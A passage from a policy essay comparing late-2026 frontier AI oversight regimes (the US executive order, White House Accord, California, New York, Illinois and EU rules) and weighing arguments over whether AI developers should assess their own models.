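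The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the framework exempts, at least for now, models that anyone can download (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). This is a serious gap, because a company can't recall these models after a bad result.

Another objection, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from AI developers. However, they have long worked for the defence agencies involved, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

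In practice, the government has more power than the order suggests, as its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. 高 reports that at the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the outlet that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its criteria.

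These interventions show that somebody other than the developer can stop a release. They are a poor substitute for a rule, because a company can't know beforehand what would trigger an intervention, and the public can't tell whether the government treats competitors alike.

### The White House Accord

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The other four members of the Frontier Model Forum signed, as did Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

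The one-page accord calls for each company to have four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives their reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no penalties. According to the National Law Review, it also has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence, on how they should test, or on whether companies must publish the results. An auditor who found a serious fault could report it only to the board.

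On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee to review compliance.

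The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any model. The companies also say only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. This may help explain why the accord leaves so much to the companies, although it says its steps may eventually become law. Zuckerberg's role doesn't make the four layers a bad idea, since banks and other regulated companies have similar ones.

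### Binding laws

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

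New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. Its SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and will create a market for auditors, who will have a financial interest in arguing for more audits.

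SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer. Read literally, the law would not require Anthropic to summarise its risk assessments when it releases those models, though a developer with even one larger model must still publish a framework.

The federal government may also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to do this, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers onerous (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*).

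Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer their models in the EU to evaluate those that pose a "systemic risk", including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act probably covers many more models than California's law does.

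The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that signs it agrees to test its models with state-of-the-art methods, to use qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and to send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The company can skip the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while few organisations are qualified.

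Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. Five of the Forum's six members signed, and Meta refused. Amazon and Microsoft have therefore accepted the more detailed European commitments but not the American accord, and Meta has done the opposite.

| Rule | Binding on companies? | Outside check on assessments |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Government cyber tests, with access for up to 30 days |
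| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | An auditor that the company chooses |
| California SB 53 | Yes | None required, but companies must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Supervision by the AI Office |
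| EU Code of Practice | Only for companies that sign it | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |

### The dispute over self-assessment

The main objection to the present system is the conflict of interest. A developer is both the maker of a model and its main assessor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its staff also know how a bad result would hurt the company. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases don't show that AI companies falsify results. But outsiders could eventually measure car exhaust and count heart attacks, whereas a false claim that a model can't help build a weapon might not come to light until someone had used the model to build one.

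Critics also object that there is no common test. The Forum agrees, and says the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. Without a standard, a company that hires its own auditor can choose one whose methods suit it. An auditor who needs the company's business next year has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks.

The third objection is that outside evaluators can't block a release. The Forum says their work complements a company's internal processes but doesn't replace them, which leaves the release decision with the company.

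Companies defend assessing their own models on grounds of expertise, security and speed. Their teams know the models best and have the most practice at drawing out what the models can do. OpenAI, for example, found jailbreaks that four outside teams had missed. This expertise is a good reason for companies to keep testing, but it does little to justify making them the only judges of the results, because checking an argument takes less inside knowledge than running every test.

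Security is a stronger argument against giving outsiders access. Any organisation that holds a model without its safeguards could have it stolen, and AISI's incident in July showed that outside testers can also make dangerous mistakes. Assessors can reduce the risk of theft by working on the company's premises and systems. That makes them more dependent on the company, but it is better than no access.

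The argument about speed also has some merit. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 90 days after GPT-6 Astra, so 90-day reviews of the two would have overlapped. But assessors could start during training, and many reviews could focus on what had changed since the previous model. Speed also matters less for a model that could cause a catastrophe than for a small update.

According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws. Google proposes an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and defend downloadable models.

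Each of these positions also suits the company's business. Strict testing before release would most burden downloadable models, which compete with the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Still, Anthropic has asked for the government to have a power that it has already used against Anthropic, which counts in the company's favour.

It would be sensible to let companies run most of the tests but require an independent assessor to review the results for any model near a threshold. The company should not be able to choose the assessor or pay it directly, and the assessor should be able to publish its conclusion. The federation's proposal comes closest to this, but it covers only cyber abilities. Another body would need to cover biology, because the best-known specialists there are small non-profits that work for the developers they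 assess.
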